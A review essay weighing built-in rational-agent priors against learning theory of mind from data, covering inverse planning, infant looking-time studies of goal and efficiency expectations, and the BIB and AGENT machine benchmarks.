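# Built-in rational-agent priors versus learning theory of mind from data

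## The two views and the question between them

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict an agent's behaviour by attributing mental states to it, such as goals, preferences and beliefs. Developmental psychologists study how early it appears in children. Computer scientists want machines to have it too, since a robot or software assistant that works with people must often infer what they want from what they do.

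People seem to make sense of others' behaviour by assuming that others have goals and pursue them without wasting effort. Researchers disagree about whether a machine needs the same assumption and where it should come from. Some think that a machine must have it from the start to match even an infant. Others expect general learning methods to acquire it, or something that works as well, given enough data. The answer matters for systems meant to learn human values by watching people, because a system with a wrong model of what produces behaviour will infer the wrong values.

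In a simple version of the problem, an agent, which can be just a coloured dot on a screen, moves towards a ball. A wall is in the way, so the dot goes around it. After this has happened several times, the experimenter removes the wall, and an observer has to predict what the dot will do next.

Most adults would say that the dot will go straight to the ball, though it has never gone straight to anything. Its movements so far fit both "this dot moves along a curve" and "this dot wants the ball and takes the shortest way open to it" equally well. The two descriptions lead to different predictions only once the wall is gone.

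Interpreting the dot's motion as aimed at the ball is called goal attribution. To prefer the second description over the first, the observer needs something that the trials did not supply. Statisticians call it a prior, meaning the probability assigned to each hypothesis before seeing the data. Machine-learning researchers use a broader term, inductive bias, for anything that makes a learner generalize one way when the data would allow another. An explicit prior is one kind of inductive bias, and so are the wiring of a neural network and the procedure that trains it. Every learner has some inductive bias, because without one it could not make any prediction about the empty floor. So the disagreement is about a particular bias, the rational-agent prior. This is the assumption, held before seeing the data, that agents have goals and pursue them efficiently.

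### The assumption as a formula

Real agents are not perfectly efficient, and modellers usually soften the assumption with the Boltzmann rule. It makes better options exponentially more likely:

P(a) is proportional to exp(beta × the value of a)

Here a is one of the available actions, and beta measures how reliably the agent takes the best one. Dividing each exponential by the sum of all the exponentials gives the probabilities.

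Suppose the wall is gone, the straight route to the ball takes 4 steps, and the old curved route takes 6. If each step counts as a loss of 1, the routes have values of −4 and −6. At beta = 1, the agent takes the straight route with probability 0.88. This probability falls to 0.60 at beta = 0.2 and to 0.50 at beta = 0, where the agent ignores route length. Only the difference between the two values matters, so routes of 104 and 106 steps would give the same probabilities.

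Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, call a model that goes from goals to actions a forward model. An inverse model goes from actions back to goals. Inverse planning runs the Boltzmann rule backwards. The observer considers each goal the agent might have, works out how probable the observed action would be for a planner with that goal, and raises or lowers its belief in the goal accordingly.

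In a second example, an agent stands in a room with two doorways. Through the left doorway, a ball is 4 steps away and a box is 6. Through the right doorway, the ball is 6 steps away and the box is 4. The observer doesn't know which object the agent wants, so it gives each a probability of 0.5. The agent goes left. At beta = 1, an agent that wants the ball goes left with probability 0.88, and one that wants the box does so with probability 0.12. The observer should therefore raise the probability that the agent wants the ball to 0.88. If the agent makes the same choice in a second room of the same kind, that probability rises further.

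| beta | Chance that the agent takes the shorter route | Belief in the ball after one choice | Belief in the ball after two choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The observer in the bottom row thinks that the agent picks doorways at random, so it learns nothing about the agent's goal, however long it watches. Assuming that the agent moves efficiently lets an observer infer the goal from the agent's movements. The same assumption lets the observer adapt when someone moves the wall, by keeping the inferred goal and planning again with the new layout.

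### Who holds what

The core-knowledge view owes most to Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard. In *What Babies Know*, Spelke (2022) argues that infants learn quickly because they begin with at least six cognitive systems that evolved long before humans did, including one for agents. Spelke (2024) writes in *Précis of What Babies Know* that infants view actions as goal-directed, efficient and causal, and that the core systems work from birth. The evidence on efficiency that Spelke cites starts at three months, so "from birth" is partly an inference, based on the argument that a system with some of the marks of core knowledge, such as abstract content and presence in other species, probably has the rest. Spelke also suggests that the agent system may be a model that simulates others acting efficiently towards valued goals, which is close to inverse planning.

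Spelke also contrasts children with machines. Programs have beaten people at chess and Go by processing more information than anyone could take in over a lifetime, whereas small children acquire common sense from far less.

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, brought this line of thought into artificial intelligence. They describe intuitive physics and intuitive psychology as "start-up software", meaning capacities that are present early and speed up later learning. Their running example is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by hopping between moving ice floes. A game-playing network from 2015 trained on about 924 hours of Frostbite and scored less than 10% of what a professional player managed after roughly two hours of practice. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched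 or beat the professional's score after at most 15 to 20 minutes of practice. The paper explains this partly by intuitive psychology, which lets someone who sees an expert steer around the birds infer that birds are dangerous without dying to one.

This is weaker evidence for a built-in prior than it looks. The sample is two researchers playing informally, and both brought decades of experience to the game. A reviewer made much the same objection about experience, and Lake and colleagues agreed, replying that people never start from scratch and that this is the secret of their success. Improved networks had also reached 96% of the professional's score by 2016, though they still needed a great deal of play. The example does establish that prior knowledge saves an enormous amount of data, but not how the players acquired that knowledge.

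The main reply came from DeepMind, the laboratory that had built the Atari network. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017) accept nearly the whole list of ingredients, including rich internal models and prior knowledge about the mental states of others, but they reject having a human engineer write these in. They want agents that build their own models. They argue that mature sciences can guide a designer in physics and theory of mind, but nobody has a comparable theory of Japanese cuisine or ice skating to copy into a machine.

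That argument is good in general but weaker here, because it concedes that theory of mind is one area where hand design is feasible. Their other argument applies more directly. Lake and colleagues had complained that a rival network, which could draw new examples of a handwritten character after seeing one, needed extensive pretraining. Botvinick and colleagues answer that a hand-built model has had pretraining too, in the form of its designer's years of experience. That is a fair point about what counts as pretraining, but it does not settle which source of knowledge takes fewer resources or is more reliable for an engineer who could use either.

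They accept generic built-in biases, as long as learning fills in what is specific to each domain. As an example, they point out that image-recognition networks are built to treat an object as the same object when it moves across the picture.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He looks back over 70 years of research and finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the domain into their programs, which improved for a while and then levelled off. General methods that could use more computation, chiefly search and learning, then overtook them. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering structure, and none of the structure itself. His examples of what to leave out include "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple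 agents, or symmetries", and a rational-agent prior is a simple way to think about agents.

The history is impressive, but it only partly bears on the present question. Sutton grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, so a planner-based model that does best on today's tests does not count against his argument, but he gives no date by which learned systems should have caught up. The successes also come from fields where answers were easy to check. A game of Go has a winner and a speech recording has a transcript, but nobody can look up what a person really wanted. Even the modern vision systems Sutton describes still use convolution, which is a built-in assumption about images, though a very general one.

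### Three questions that the dispute runs together

Put side by side, these authors disagree less than their reputations suggest, partly because they are often answering different questions:

- Do infants have the principle of efficient action innately?
- Must engineers supply it to a machine?
- Must a successful system end up representing it, however it got there?

Spelke thinks infants have an innate principle for understanding others' actions. Other psychologists disagree, and on one rival account, infants learn to understand others' actions from their own experience of acting. The answer has little bearing on whether engineers should build the principle into a system or train the system to learn it. Evolution would have produced an innate principle through hundreds of millions of years of trial and error, and an engineer might get the same result from a long training run. If babies instead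 learn the principle in their first weeks, a programmer could still find it convenient to write it in.

Lake and colleagues are much more cautious about what engineers must do than people tend to remember. They call themselves "agnostic" about the origins of their key ingredients, which may be learned, built in or enriched by experience. They mention that intuitive psychology could grow out of something as simple as a tendency to notice things that move other things. But they insist that the ingredients must be present and in use.

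So Lake and colleagues are mainly committed to a claim about representation. They consider whether intuitive psychology is just a collection of visual cues, and test the idea on an example in which one agent is heading for a box and another blocks its way. A simple cue, "whoever blocks someone's path is bad", gives the right answer. But if the first agent is a known villain, or the box contains something harmful that the agent doesn't know about, the blocker looks helpful and the cue needs an exception. More changes to the story require more exceptions, whereas a model with goals, beliefs and costs can handle them all with the same mechanism. Lake and colleagues accept that a network with a tremendous amount of training might approximate an infant's reasoning without any general concept of goals, but they doubt it would work if the setting changed. They had no results to go on in 2016 because,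 by their account, nobody had yet applied deep networks to such scenes.

Botvinick and colleagues could accept all of that, since they also want internal models that include other minds. Sutton might disagree, because *The Bitter Lesson* maintains that the contents of minds are endlessly complex. If so, "agents maximize value minus cost" is a researcher's simplification, and a good learned system may contain nothing that resembles it.

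The researchers who made the tests leave open whether machines should learn an understanding of agents or have it built in. AGENT is a benchmark of 3D animations based on infant studies, and BIB, the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, is a set of simpler grid-world videos for infants and machines. *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) concludes that to pass at human level a model "must acquire or have built-in representations of how agents plan". It allows for learning even though its co-authors include Spelke, Tenenbaum and Ullman, three of the researchers most closely associated with built-in knowledge. *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023), which Lake co-authored, tested babies and neural networks on BIB. It says that machines might need to start from infants' core abilities, "whether achieved through learning-driven or engineered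 approaches", and cites Botvinick and colleagues on this point.

The claim that engineers must supply the prior is therefore stronger than anything the test makers assert. If a network fails AGENT or BIB, its particular training did not produce the principle. That is some evidence that the principle is hard to learn, but far from enough to show that no training could produce it.

### Where the views come apart

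If both sides allow that a machine might learn the principle, they still differ in what they should expect to see along the way.

The two views differ most obviously on how much data a system needs. On the core-knowledge view, a learner without the prior should need vastly more examples than one with it, and may never fully match it. On the scaling view, the prior gives a real but temporary advantage. Ho and Griffiths describe a similar pattern in research on how adults choose between gambles. In a 2015 competition with only 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, models built on psychological theory beat off-the-shelf machine learning. In a later competition with 210 pairs, generic learning methods came out ahead. With more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network predicted people's choices better than every existing theory. Yet a model that mixed the classic theories eventually did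 equally well, and reached high accuracy much sooner. Choosing between gambles is very different from watching a dot go round a wall, and the networks received each problem as a tidy list of numbers. Still, the pattern suggests that a comparison at a single amount of data can favour either side.

New layouts are a harder test, and the missing wall is the simplest example. A system with a built-in planner should cope with any floor plan on which it can work out the routes. A system trained on recorded movements should do well on layouts like those in its training set and become less reliable as layouts differ more from them, unless training has taught it something equivalent to planning. Ho and Griffiths also expect generalization to remain difficult for machine learning, but they warn that the assumption that people are rational, though it extends to any new situation, is false as a description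 of people. A built-in planner can therefore make wrong predictions in new situations as easily as right ones.

The remaining case is an agent that acts inefficiently, such as a dot that takes the 6-step route when there was never a wall. An observer with a rational-agent prior could decide that the dot is careless and lower its estimate of beta. The estimate can fall quickly. An observer that starts out 95% sure that beta is 1, with the other 5% on beta = 0, is 82% sure after one pointless detour, 52% after two, and 20% after three. Or the observer could keep the prior and look for a hidden reason, such as an unseen obstacle. It could also treat the carelessness as specific to the old room and expect efficient movement again in a new one, which is how Stojnić and colleagues interpret their infants' behavior. The rational-agent prior does not by itself determine which of these an observer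 should do. For a learned system, the answer should depend on the agents in its training data. A system trained only on efficient agents has had no chance to learn what a detour means. If many of the agents were clumsy in the ways that people are, the system might learn to predict clumsy people better than a fixed value of beta would allow.

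## Infant experiments: what babies expect of agents and how they come to expect it

Babies cannot say what they expect an agent to do, so psychologists time how long they look at different outcomes. In a violation-of-expectation study, an infant first watches one scene several times. Experimenters either show the scene a fixed number of times or repeat it until the infant loses interest (habituation), usually until it looks for only half as long as it did at first. The infant then sees an expected outcome and an unexpected one. If infants on average look longer at the unexpected one, the experimenters conclude that the infants had the expectation.

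Babies also look longer at anything new, which alone could produce the same result. Experimenters therefore try to make the expected outcome look at least as new as the unexpected one. With the wall gone, the curved path is familiar but the infant has never seen the straight path, so a baby responding only to novelty should look longer at the straight one.

Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled data from 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months in 76 studies of how infants reason about objects and agents. The infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer, or roughly 25% longer, at unexpected outcomes than at expected ones. They also looked 1.7 seconds longer at the expected outcome than at the last repetition of the old scene, a comparison that isolates the effect of visual novelty. Infants who lost interest faster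 during the repetitions reacted more strongly to visual novelty, but no more strongly to unexpected events. This suggests that the two reactions don't both come from a preference for new shapes and paths.

The effect is small, though, at 0.29 standard deviations. One check suggested that small studies with disappointing results were missing from the literature, and correcting for them reduced the estimate to 0.17. A second check found no such bias. Most of the groups described below contain 20 to 30 infants, which is too few to reliably detect an effect this small, so a lack of preference in one group is only weak evidence that those infants expected nothing.

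### From needless detours to a sense of cost

*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995) reports the best-known version of the wall experiment. One group of twelve-month-olds watched an animated agent jump over an obstacle to reach its goal. A control group watched the same jump with the obstacle beyond the goal, so the agent had no reason to jump. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. Infants in the first group looked longer when the agent repeated the jump than when it went straight to the goal. The control infants showed no such preference, so a general liking for jumps does not explain the first group's result.

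Amanda Woodward (1998) tested whether infants attribute goals to a reaching human hand. Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023) describe the design as classic in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*. An infant repeatedly sees a person reach for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. The toys then swap places. Six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when the person reached left for the ball than when the person reached right for the bear. They had connected the reach with the toy rather than the location. Nine-month-olds did not show this pattern when a rod, rather than a hand, touched the toy, and five-month-olds showed a weaker version of it with the hand.

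Woodward's experiment tests whether infants attribute goals, but not whether they expect efficiency, because both of the final reaches are direct. The goal is also ambiguous. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out that a person who takes the bear may want the bear or may want to avoid the ball, and researchers had usually assumed the former. Later work counts against the simplest explanation, that babies just learn to associate the hand with the bear. If the bear is the only toy at first, infants do not look longer when the hand later reaches for a newly added ball. The association account predicts that they would, since an association should form at least as easily with one toy as with two. Inverse planning predicts that they would not, since an observer learns little about a person's preference when that person had nothing else to choose.

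Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, describe the infant's reasoning as a relation between an action, a goal and the constraints of the situation. If the action is efficient, an observer who knows two of these can work out the third. In the wall experiment, the infant knows the goal and the new layout, and predicts the action. Csibra, Biro and colleagues (2003), in *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively*, tested the other two inferences. They found that twelve-month-olds, but not nine-month-olds, could infer a goal from an action they had not seen completed and a hidden obstacle from an agent's detour.

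The hidden obstacle is particularly good evidence, because a rule such as "agents go straight when nothing is in the way" would not obviously let a baby infer what stands behind a screen. Wagner and Carey (2005), in *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, later repeated a modified version of the unfinished-action experiment with better controls for how much movement the infants saw, but they did not repeat the hidden-obstacle experiment.

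That rule about straight paths could still explain the original wall experiment. So could learning during the session, since an infant might notice that this agent always jumps just high enough. *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions* (Liu and Spelke, 2017) reports three experiments designed to rule out both explanations, each with 20 six-month-olds. A smiling ball jumped to reach a cone. In the first experiment, it cleared barriers of various heights, always by the same margin. Then a much lower barrier stood in its way, and it made either a low jump or one of its old high jumps. The second experiment used the same movements but put every barrier beyond the cone, so the jumps were pointless. The third began with those pointless jumps and then, for the first time, put a barrier in the ball's way.

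| Experiment | Jumps seen first | Situation at test | Looking at high jump | Looking at low jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Over tall barriers | Low barrier in the way | 16.2 s | 11.4 s |
| 2 | Pointless | Nothing in the way | 11.2 s | 12.8 s |
| 3 | Pointless | Low barrier in the way | 12.5 s | 10.2 s |

In the first experiment both jumps follow a curve, so a preference for straight lines cannot explain a difference in how long infants look at them. The third experiment is the most interesting because the infants had only seen the ball move inefficiently, yet they looked longer at the high jump once there was a real obstacle to clear. They could not have learned from the ball's earlier behaviour that it was efficient. Liu and Spelke conclude that infants hold an overhypothesis, a general assumption about agents that seeing one individual act inefficiently does not overturn.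 This assumption is close to the rational-agent prior.

The sample is small for such a strong conclusion. The contrast between the first two experiments, which rules out a simple preference for high jumps, is not statistically significant without one unusual infant. The infants may also have compared only path lengths. Liu and Spelke say that nobody had shown whether babies expect agents to minimize physical effort or the difficulty of planning.

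Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed ten-month-olds an agent that approached two objects equally often but worked harder to reach one of them. The infants expected the agent to prefer that object. According to the conference version, *What's worth the effort*, this held whether the work was a longer path or a steeper slope, which suggests that infants were tracking something more general than distance.

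### Four accounts of the source

Spelke attributes the expectation to the innate core system for agents. According to Stojnić and colleagues' summary, this system also covers what agents can perceive.

Gergely and Csibra also give infants a general principle of rational action, but they think one-year-olds can apply it without attributing mental states. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) illustrates the difference with the chicken that crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by its outcome, while "It wanted to be on the other side" adds a desire in the chicken's mind. In their view, infants begin by explaining actions by their outcomes and later extend these explanations to include beliefs and desires.

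Renée Baillargeon thinks infants attribute mental states to agents much earlier. On her account, infants expect agents to act efficiently given what those agents want and know.

All three accounts make the same prediction when a wall is in plain sight. Their predictions differ when the agent is missing some information, for example when a second toy is hidden from the person reaching. Luo and Johnson reported in 2009 that six-month-olds take account of what an agent can see, which fits the views of Baillargeon and Spelke well. Gergely and Csibra could reply that a blocked view is another constraint of the situation, like a wall, so the finding does not decide between the accounts.

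Woodward's account differs more sharply about origins. It holds that infants learn about actions one at a time, largely by performing them, so a baby that has learned to grasp can understand grasping in others. *The sticky mittens paradigm*, a critical review, describes a good deal of evidence for this link between performing actions and understanding them. For instance, six-month-olds who reach well predict the goals of other people's reaches better than clumsier infants of the same age. The review says most of this evidence is descriptive or correlational, so a baby who is ahead in general might simply be better at both reaching and predicting. Some of the account's appeal came from mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when an animal acts and when it watches the same action. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2025), reviewing 25 years of research on the link, say many of the larger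 claims about those cells have since come under deserved scrutiny.

The red ball result is hard to explain on a strict version of this account, because six-month-olds have never jumped over anything. *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy* (Király, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2003) contrasts Woodward's "narrow scope" view, that young infants see goals only in very familiar actions such as grasping, with Gergely and Csibra's view that infants can see goals in any action that has the right cues. The results with animated agents favour the second view. But a defender of the account could say that by six months babies have reached for enough things to generalize, and testing this requires babies who have not reached for anything.

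### Babies who cannot yet reach

Three-month-olds cannot pick up objects. In 2005, Sommerville, Woodward and Needham gave some of them a few minutes of practice with "sticky mittens", which had Velcro that let them lift soft toys by batting at them. These infants then treated another person's reach as aimed at a particular toy, while untrained infants did not. In 2013, Skerry, Carey and Spelke extended the result to expectations of efficient action. Infants who had practised with the mittens looked longer when a person kept reaching in an arc after a barrier was removed.

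Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) argue in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants* that this result is not the direct support for Woodward that it appears to be. They give two reasons. First, the infants attributed goals only to people who wore the same mittens and touched the same toys, whereas someone with a new general concept of goals would have applied it more widely. Second, the infants coped with barriers, though their practice had included none. A few minutes of swatting at toys can hardly have taught them about detours, so they probably understood something about reaching beforehand.

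Liu and colleagues suspected that untrained infants already expect efficient action but cannot tell that picking something up is an example of it. How a hand lifts a ball depends on grip and weight, which a baby cannot see. Liu (2021) describes the infants as unsure whether reaching is an intentional action with effects at all. To make the effect obvious, the experimenters showed infants a gloved hand reaching over a barrier and touching a ball, which lit up at once.

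The 152 infants in the five experiments averaged 107 days old, and none had practised with mittens. When the gloved hand picked the ball up, they looked about equally at the direct reach and the needless arc. With a bare hand, they looked slightly longer at the arc. When a touch lit the ball, they looked at the arc for 15.4 seconds and the direct reach for 12.4. A control group for whom the barrier had never been in the way looked slightly longer at the direct reach. When the hand stopped 2 cm short and the ball lit up half a second later, the preference for the arc disappeared. Liu and colleagues then repeated the contact and gap conditions in a preregistered experiment with 52 new infants. The infants looked at the arc for 12.2 seconds and the direct reach for 7.8 when the hand touched the ball, but again showed no clear preference when it stopped short.

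That well-controlled result shows that babies can react to an inefficient reach before they have reached for things themselves. But Liu and colleagues concede that the infants may have noticed only that a relevant obstacle was gone, without expecting the most efficient path. Nobody had yet compared slightly inefficient reaches with very inefficient ones at this age, as Liu and Spelke had with six-month-olds.

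Woo and colleagues found that untrained three-month-olds could work out whether a person was reaching for an object or for a place, if the person's earlier reaches made this clear. In Woodward's original design, the toys stay put until the test, so every earlier reach for the same object is also a reach to the same place. Younger babies may fail there because the evidence is ambiguous, not because they lack the idea of a goal.

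Liu and Almeida (2023), in *Knowing before doing*, pooled studies of this age group, with data from 650 infants in 30 conditions. Results depended most on whether the action had a visible effect on contact and whether the goal was unambiguous. For the experiments on goals, their simpler Bayesian model, reported in the supplement, gave a 98% probability that an unambiguous goal increased infants' surprise and an 83% probability that mittens training did. A more elaborate model, which allowed effects to vary more between experiments and papers, lowered these to 83% and 67%, and no effect was clearly different from zero. The simpler model fitted the data better. The pooled evidence is somewhat against the motor account but does not refute it, and it comes from only a few laboratories.

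Sticky-mittens training has not always worked. In *A Pre-registered sticky mittens study*, van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022) assigned 96 Swedish three-month-olds to two weeks of daily mittens practice, to watching someone else, or to no training. The practice did not improve their reaching. The study measured motor skill, not understanding of other people, so it does not contradict the 2005 finding, but it makes the mittens seem a less dependable way to give babies experience.

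Action experience does seem to help older infants. Chung, Filippi and Woodward (2024), in *Infant action understanding*, trained nine-month-olds to use a tool and found that they then understood others' actions better, especially if they had started out less skilled. Training might work by giving babies information rather than through the movement itself, since a baby who pulls a toy along with a mitten also sees clearly what hands do to toys. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026), in *Exploring infant action processing*, take this possibility seriously and want experiments that separate the two explanations.

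### Infants who expect the usual path

A different challenge comes from researchers who think infants mostly predict whatever they have seen most often. In 2011 Markus Paulus and colleagues showed nine-month-olds and adults an agent that repeatedly walked the longer of two paths to its goal because the shorter one was impassable. Then the short path opened, and the experimenters recorded where people looked before the agent chose a path. Infants and adults both looked first towards the long path. After seeing the agent take the short one, the adults changed their prediction, but the infants kept looking towards the long path.

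Adults also looked first towards the old path, though they certainly know that people take short cuts, so a first glance there cannot show that someone lacks the principle of efficient action. The infants' failure to switch is stronger evidence, and suggests that at nine months the principle, if present, does not control where babies look in anticipation of an action.

An influential study by Cannon and Woodward (2012) reported that after 11-month-olds watch a hand grasp one of two toys, they look ahead to that toy even when the toys have swapped places. Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, tried to replicate this result in several laboratories and could not. Their infants looked ahead along the path the hand had taken before. FORRT's replication atlas lists no other attempt to replicate the 2012 study.

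These findings seriously weaken the claim that infants use goals to predict actions as they unfold, but they weaken the looking-time results less. Many laboratories have replicated Woodward's 1998 finding, and frequency learning alone predicts the wrong outcome in both classic designs. A baby that expected the usual path should have been surprised when the agent went straight, and when the hand went to a new place for the old toy. Infants were instead more surprised when the agent or hand took its usual path. Perhaps a baby can notice afterward that a detour was pointless, but cannot work out the better route in the second or so before the agent moves.

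Slightly older children can apparently do so. *Infants expect an agent to choose a goal that can be reached* used eye-tracking with 14- to 16-month-olds. When two identical outcomes took different amounts of effort to reach, the infants looked more towards the one that took less. The task differed from Paulus's, so the two results do not clearly show how this ability develops between nine and sixteen months.

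Uithol and Paulus (2014) argue in *What do infants understand of others' action* that the term "action understanding" covers a mixture of mechanisms for association and prediction. If they are right, it may be a mistake to ask whether a single principle is innate, because habit could guide where a baby looks while something else determines what surprises it. The contrast between the two measures fits this account fairly well. But the mixture must still include some mechanism that makes needless effort surprising, and simple frequency learning is a poor candidate.

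### Early is not the same as innate

None of these experiments tested newborns. The youngest babies in Liu and Almeida's data were about ten weeks old. At nine waking hours a day, an infant of 107 days has had over 960 hours of experience, slightly more than the 924 hours of Frostbite the Atari network trained on. Much of that experience includes seeing people reach for things, generally by the shortest path. Liu and colleagues accept that their infants could have learned from watching others that agents change objects by touching them. Their experiments show that babies don't need to have reached for things themselves to form these expectations, but they don't rule out learning by observation.

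To rule out observation as well, an experimenter has to control everything an animal sees from birth. This is possible with chicks, which can see and walk soon after hatching and imprint on a moving object, following it as they would their mother. In 2010, Mascalzoni, Regolin and Vallortigara found that chicks raised under controlled conditions preferred to imprint on objects that had taken part in causal events. A later study found that newborn human babies look more at causal collisions than at similar events without a cause. Both results favour an innate sensitivity to causation. Neither study involved a goal, an obstacle or a wasted movement, and Liu and colleagues say that nobody has shown any newborn, animal or human, attributing causal powers to agents.

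The best evidence for something innate concerns a much simpler ability than expecting efficient action, though that ability may be enough to get a learner started. Liu and colleagues cite a computer model by Shimon Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) that starts with little more than a way to detect "movers", things that set other things in motion, and uses it to learn what hands look like and where people are looking. The model did not learn that agents are efficient, but it shows how a small built-in bias can direct a learner to the right data, much as Lake and colleagues suggested when discussing the possible origins of intuitive psychology.

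In an MIT article that Medical Xpress (2017) republished, Tomer Ullman, a co-author of the study of ten-month-olds, asked whether infants begin with a blank slate, with a rudimentary understanding of goals and beliefs, or with all the machinery built in. The work with three-month-olds makes it unlikely that babies must learn everything from their own actions. It does not show whether they start with a rudimentary understanding or a complete one. Looking times alone probably never will, because they measure what a baby expects at the time of the test, not how the expectation arose.

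Even if researchers found the full principle in newborns, a machine that can train on far more behaviour than any baby sees might not need it built in. To show that the machine does need it, researchers would have to give plenty of data to learners with and without the built-in principle, and see whether those without it still fail. Infant experiments can't make this comparison because researchers can't remove what a baby is born with.

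## Two machine tests made from infant experiments

Researchers can make that comparison with machines, because they decide what a machine starts with and everything it sees. They also need a test that suits both machines and babies. Two groups each published such a test in 2021, turning the classic infant experiments into videos that a program can generate by the thousand.

### BIB: shapes on a grid

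*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) shows agents as plain shapes, without eyes or limbs, moving around a 10-by-10 grid viewed from above. Each episode has eight familiarization trials and then a test trial with two alternative endings, one expected and one unexpected. The benchmark has five tasks, each with 1,000 episodes.

The preference task adapts Woodward's experiment with the reaching hand. Suppose a grey agent always starts from the same square, with a heart on the left of the grid and a star on the right. It goes to the heart eight times. Then the heart and the star swap places. The agent either takes a new path to the heart or follows its old path to the star.

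Before the swap, the rules "it goes to the heart" and "it goes left" predict the same movements. After the swap, an observer that has learned the heart rule finds the old path surprising, while one that has learned the left rule finds the new path surprising. A third observer might ignore the agent's history and expect it to go to the nearer object. Gandhi and colleagues balanced the distances, so this observer would be right about half the time. A score near 100% therefore suggests that a model tracks objects, a score near 0% that it tracks places, and a score near 50% that it has learned neither rule.

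The other four tasks work in a similar way:

- **Multiple agents.** One agent keeps choosing the same object. At test, either this agent or a newcomer goes to the other object, which should be more surprising from the familiar agent.
- **Inaccessible goals.** The agent abandons its usual object for the other one. This should be more surprising if the usual object is still within reach than if walls surround it.
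- **Efficiency.** This is the wall experiment on a grid. In one version the inefficient path exactly repeats the old detour, and in another it takes the same time as the efficient path. A further comparison introduces an agent that made detours from the start, with nothing in its way.
- **Instrumental action.** The agent fetches a key to remove a green barrier around an object. At test, it should go for the key only if the barrier still blocks the object.

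Before the test, a model can train on 28,000 background episodes. They show the ingredients of the tasks separately.

| Training task | Episodes | What the model sees | What the test changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single object | 10,000 | An agent finds its way to the only object | There are two objects, or the barriers move |
| Preference | 10,000 | An agent keeps choosing one of two objects right beside it | The objects are farther away |
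| Change of agent | 4,000 | A new agent takes over during the episode, with one object nearby | There are two objects, and the newcomer arrives only at test |
| Key and barrier | 4,000 | An agent uses a key to get out of an enclosure | The barrier encloses the object instead |

To pass the preference task, a model has to combine the navigation shown in one kind of training episode with the preferences shown in another. The training episodes include only expected outcomes, with no examples of violations. The agents in these episodes also all move efficiently, so a model trained on nothing else can't learn what to expect of an inefficient agent.

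Gandhi and colleagues offer these episodes as a generous substitute for the few minutes in which a baby gets used to the display. They do not intend models to rely on the episodes alone, and they allow extra pretraining or built-in knowledge. This matters when interpreting failures, because a network that has seen only the 28,000 episodes lacks the months of experience with agents that a baby brings to the test.

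### Turning surprise into a score

For a machine, prediction error takes the place of looking time. Researchers show the model the familiarization trials, and it then predicts the test trial step by step, either the agent's next move or the whole next video frame. Gandhi and colleagues measure surprise as the largest error in each video. The model gets a pair right if this error is larger for the unexpected ending than for the expected one, for example 0.45 versus 0.30. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right, and guessing gives 50%. Researchers still use much the same method to test video models on physics, as *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) describes.

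Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two errors. A model gets full credit for an error of 0.300 on the expected ending and 0.301 on the unexpected one. It also gets full credit if it predicts both endings badly, as long as its error is even slightly smaller on the expected one. Gandhi and colleagues also chose the largest error because alternatives such as the average error gave their networks lower scores, so the published figures are the most favorable ones.

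### AGENT: ramps, walls and adult judges

Shu and colleagues built AGENT from 8,400 three-dimensional animations, arranged into 3,360 trials. Its agents jump over walls, climb ramps and cross gaps in the floor. Each trial has one to four familiarization videos. As in BIB, the training trials contain only expected outcomes.

Two of AGENT's four scenarios, goal preferences and action efficiency, overlap with BIB's tasks. In the "unobserved constraints" scenario, which comes from Csibra and colleagues' hidden-obstacle experiment, an agent makes a detour behind a screen. The screen then falls and reveals either an obstacle that explains the detour or a scene that made it unnecessary. The "cost-reward trade-offs" scenario follows the study of ten-month-olds who judged an agent's preferences from its effort. An agent gets over a medium-sized obstacle for one object but gives up at a similar obstacle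 when the other object is behind it. Then both objects appear together, and the agent should choose the one it worked harder for.

The scenarios contain 13 types of trial in total, many of them designed to detect shortcuts. For instance, a model might learn that agents jump whenever there is a wall. So in one type the wall is out of the agent's way, in another it is lower, and in a third the obstacle has a door or a bridge. A model that always predicts the straightest possible path would pass all of these, so in another type the surprising agent goes straight through the wall.

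Shu and colleagues also vary the training data. In one test, they hold out a single trial type, such as the one with doors and bridges, and train the model on the other types in that scenario. In another, they hold out a whole scenario and train on the remaining three. In harder versions, they train on only one type or one scenario and test on the rest. Gandhi and colleagues consider the differences between AGENT's training and test sets relatively minor, and prefer BIB's single fixed split, which requires a model to combine several kinds of training.

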